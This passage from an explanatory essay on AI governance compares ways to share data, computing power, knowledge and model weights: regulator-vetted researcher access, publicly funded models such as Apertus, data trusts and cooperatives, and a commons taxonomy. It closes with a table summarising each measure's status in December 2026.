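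The EU has a better arrangement for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers qualify, and the largest platforms must then give them data for studying certain risks. A similar rule for AI could require a company to provide a fixed version of a model, including its weights on a secure machine, and forbid it to veto the results. An academic could then test, without the company's permission, whether fine-tuning removes a safeguard. Researchers would gain knowledge of the model, and the regulator would take over the company's power to choose them. Each additional person with access to the weights makes a leak more likely, so this arrangement suits a few secure laboratories better than thousands of users. It also wouldn't help a volunteer who wanted to adapt the model for their own project.

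### Public AI

Under the measures described so far, communities still depend on someone else to train the model. Tan and colleagues argue that open source needs "public AI", meaning public money and institutions that make models usable and keep them running. Governments already pay for some pre-training, and the proposal would extend public funding to data, post-training and hosting, because weights are of little use to people who cannot afford to run or adapt them. Universities, national laboratories, non-profits and other institutions accountable to the public would run the models, and companies would be required, or at least encouraged, to make commitments of their own.

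Tan and colleagues compare the economics of a model to those of a lighthouse. The light costs nothing extra for each ship that uses it, but somebody has to build and maintain the lighthouse, and shipowners used to pay for this through harbour dues. Similarly, anyone can copy a model's weights at no extra cost, but the computing power behind each answer costs money. Whoever collects payment for that computing power has a good deal of influence over who can use the model.

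The Swiss model Apertus is a working example. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, with the data recipe and training code. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens on a public supercomputer. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which would cost roughly $9 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The team excluded text from websites that disallowed AI crawlers, even where an older copy of the web included it. A public project could therefore settle part of the consent question before training, which nobody can do afterwards. Public AI, the network Tan belongs to, let people use the model for free without their own GPUs.

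Cost is the most obvious objection. Nine million dollars is modest for a government, but a frontier model costs far more, and hosting costs rise with the number of users. Apertus was well behind the best models when it came out. This matters less if the aim is to provide models that most people can use and check. Most of the models people download are small, and a public body could train many of those for the price of one Apertus. Public money can also support maintainers. France has funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*.

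Europe has already spread its grants too thinly over national models, and may continue to do so. OpenEuroLLM, the largest current attempt at a joint open multilingual model, began in February 2025 with 20 organisations and a three-year budget of 37.4 million euros, plus time on public supercomputers. Split equally, that is less than 2 million euros per organisation, and several other European groups are building their own multilingual models. Putting everything into one project would produce a stronger model, but speakers of Estonian or Maltese might have less influence over it than over a small model made at home. Keeping several models but sharing data and post-training tools would avoid some of this waste.

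The United States shares computing power and data with researchers mainly through a pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource. The CREATE AI Act would make the programme permanent, and the House Science Committee passed the bill in the summer of 2026.

State control is the most serious objection. A government that pays for the data, the training and the hosting could favour its own account of history or withdraw support from a project that embarrasses it. Webster notes that Chinese developers already build some political discipline into their models' weights. The informal reporting line from CAISI to the White House shows how easily even a democratic government can put pressure on a technical body. Fixed terms for board members, multi-year funding and more than one funder would help. So would publishing the data and recipe, since outsiders could then see what the government had left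 out and another funder could pay to train the model differently. A public model is also less threatening while people can choose private ones, and the proposal does not require anyone to give them up.

### Data trusts and cooperatives

Communities can also try to control data before a developer gets it. Suppose members of the rare-illness forum have years of private notes on their symptoms that no crawler has copied. They could place the notes in a data trust, where a trustee holds the data and has a legal duty to act in the members' interests. The trustee might license the notes for a medical model but refuse an advertising company. The members could instead form a data cooperative, which they would own and run, much as customers own a credit union. This would give them a vote but require more work from them than a trust.

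Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, shows what a community can do with data it controls. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of speech recordings in ten days, then used them to train its own speech-recognition software. It has refused to give the recordings to large technology companies and requires anyone who uses them to do so in a way that benefits Māori. The community could do this because nobody else had comparable recordings and because speech recognition takes far less computing power than a large language model.

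Most text on the web offers no such leverage. Companies copied much of it years ago, and a developer that cannot agree terms with one forum can usually use another. Trusts and cooperatives therefore suit data that companies still lack, such as medical records and recordings of neglected languages. They might also suit records of how people use AI, which are the data open projects need most. Programmers could run coding agents through open-source tools and give the logs to a cooperative, which would remove passwords and private files and share the logs with open projects on agreed terms. The obstacle is that leading closed models cost more to use through such tools.

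Data owners can sometimes help train a model without handing over their data. In federated learning, for example, hospitals can each train a copy of a shared model on their own records and send only the changes to the weights to a coordinator, which combines them. A hospital can leave before the next round, but the changes it has already sent remain mixed into the shared model, as the effects of any other training data do.

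Garrido-Merchán places such arrangements in a taxonomy of what he calls commons-governed AI. One axis lists five resources that a group might hold in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests), and energy. The other lists the functions a group performs over each resource, drawn from Ostrom's eight conditions. He locates ten recurring types of institution among the 40 combinations. He considers a resource a commons if the group makes decisions about it collectively, however easy or hard the resource is to copy. A public supercomputer would therefore qualify if the research groups that use it helped write the rules for sharing it, but not if officials chose every project.

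The taxonomy helps show what an institution lacks. The forum's data trust could decide who belongs, what the notes may be used for and who checks compliance, but its control would extend only to data. It could not enforce its terms inside a company's training run without access to the company's records, and it would have no GPUs to train its own model. Garrido-Merchán names the shortage of computing power as one of the main constraints on AI commons, together with free-riding, where people take from a shared resource without contributing. A trust that joined a public computing programme would get round the shortage, but it would depend on the government that runs the programme.

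The table gives the answers to the two questions for each measure, with its status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Resource it moves | Who gains the power to decide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some knowledge about training data, to the public | The European Commission | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US testing framework | Early access to the strongest closed models, to officials and trusted partners | Developers and federal agencies together | Voluntary, and reportedly exempts open-weight models |
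| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Knowledge about how open models compare, to the public | The US Commerce Department | Passed a House subcommittee in September |
| China's policy on release | Weights, to everyone, while Beijing allows it | The Chinese government | Balance between openness and control undecided |
| US controls on chips and rented computing | Computing power, away from Chinese developers | The US Commerce Department | Rule on overseas data centres in effect since November |
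| Antitrust bargain | Weights of American models, to everyone | Congress and the evaluators | Proposal |
| Staged release | Weights, but later | The developer, unless a law lets someone else stop the next stage | Practised voluntarily |
| Vetted access | Knowledge and sometimes weights, to selected researchers | The developer now, or a regulator under a rule like the one for social media | Limited and revocable |
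| Public AI | Data, computing power and know-how, to public institutions and their users | Those institutions and their funders | Working examples below the frontier |
| Data trusts and cooperatives | Data, to the people it comes from | Trustees or members | Working examples on a small scale |
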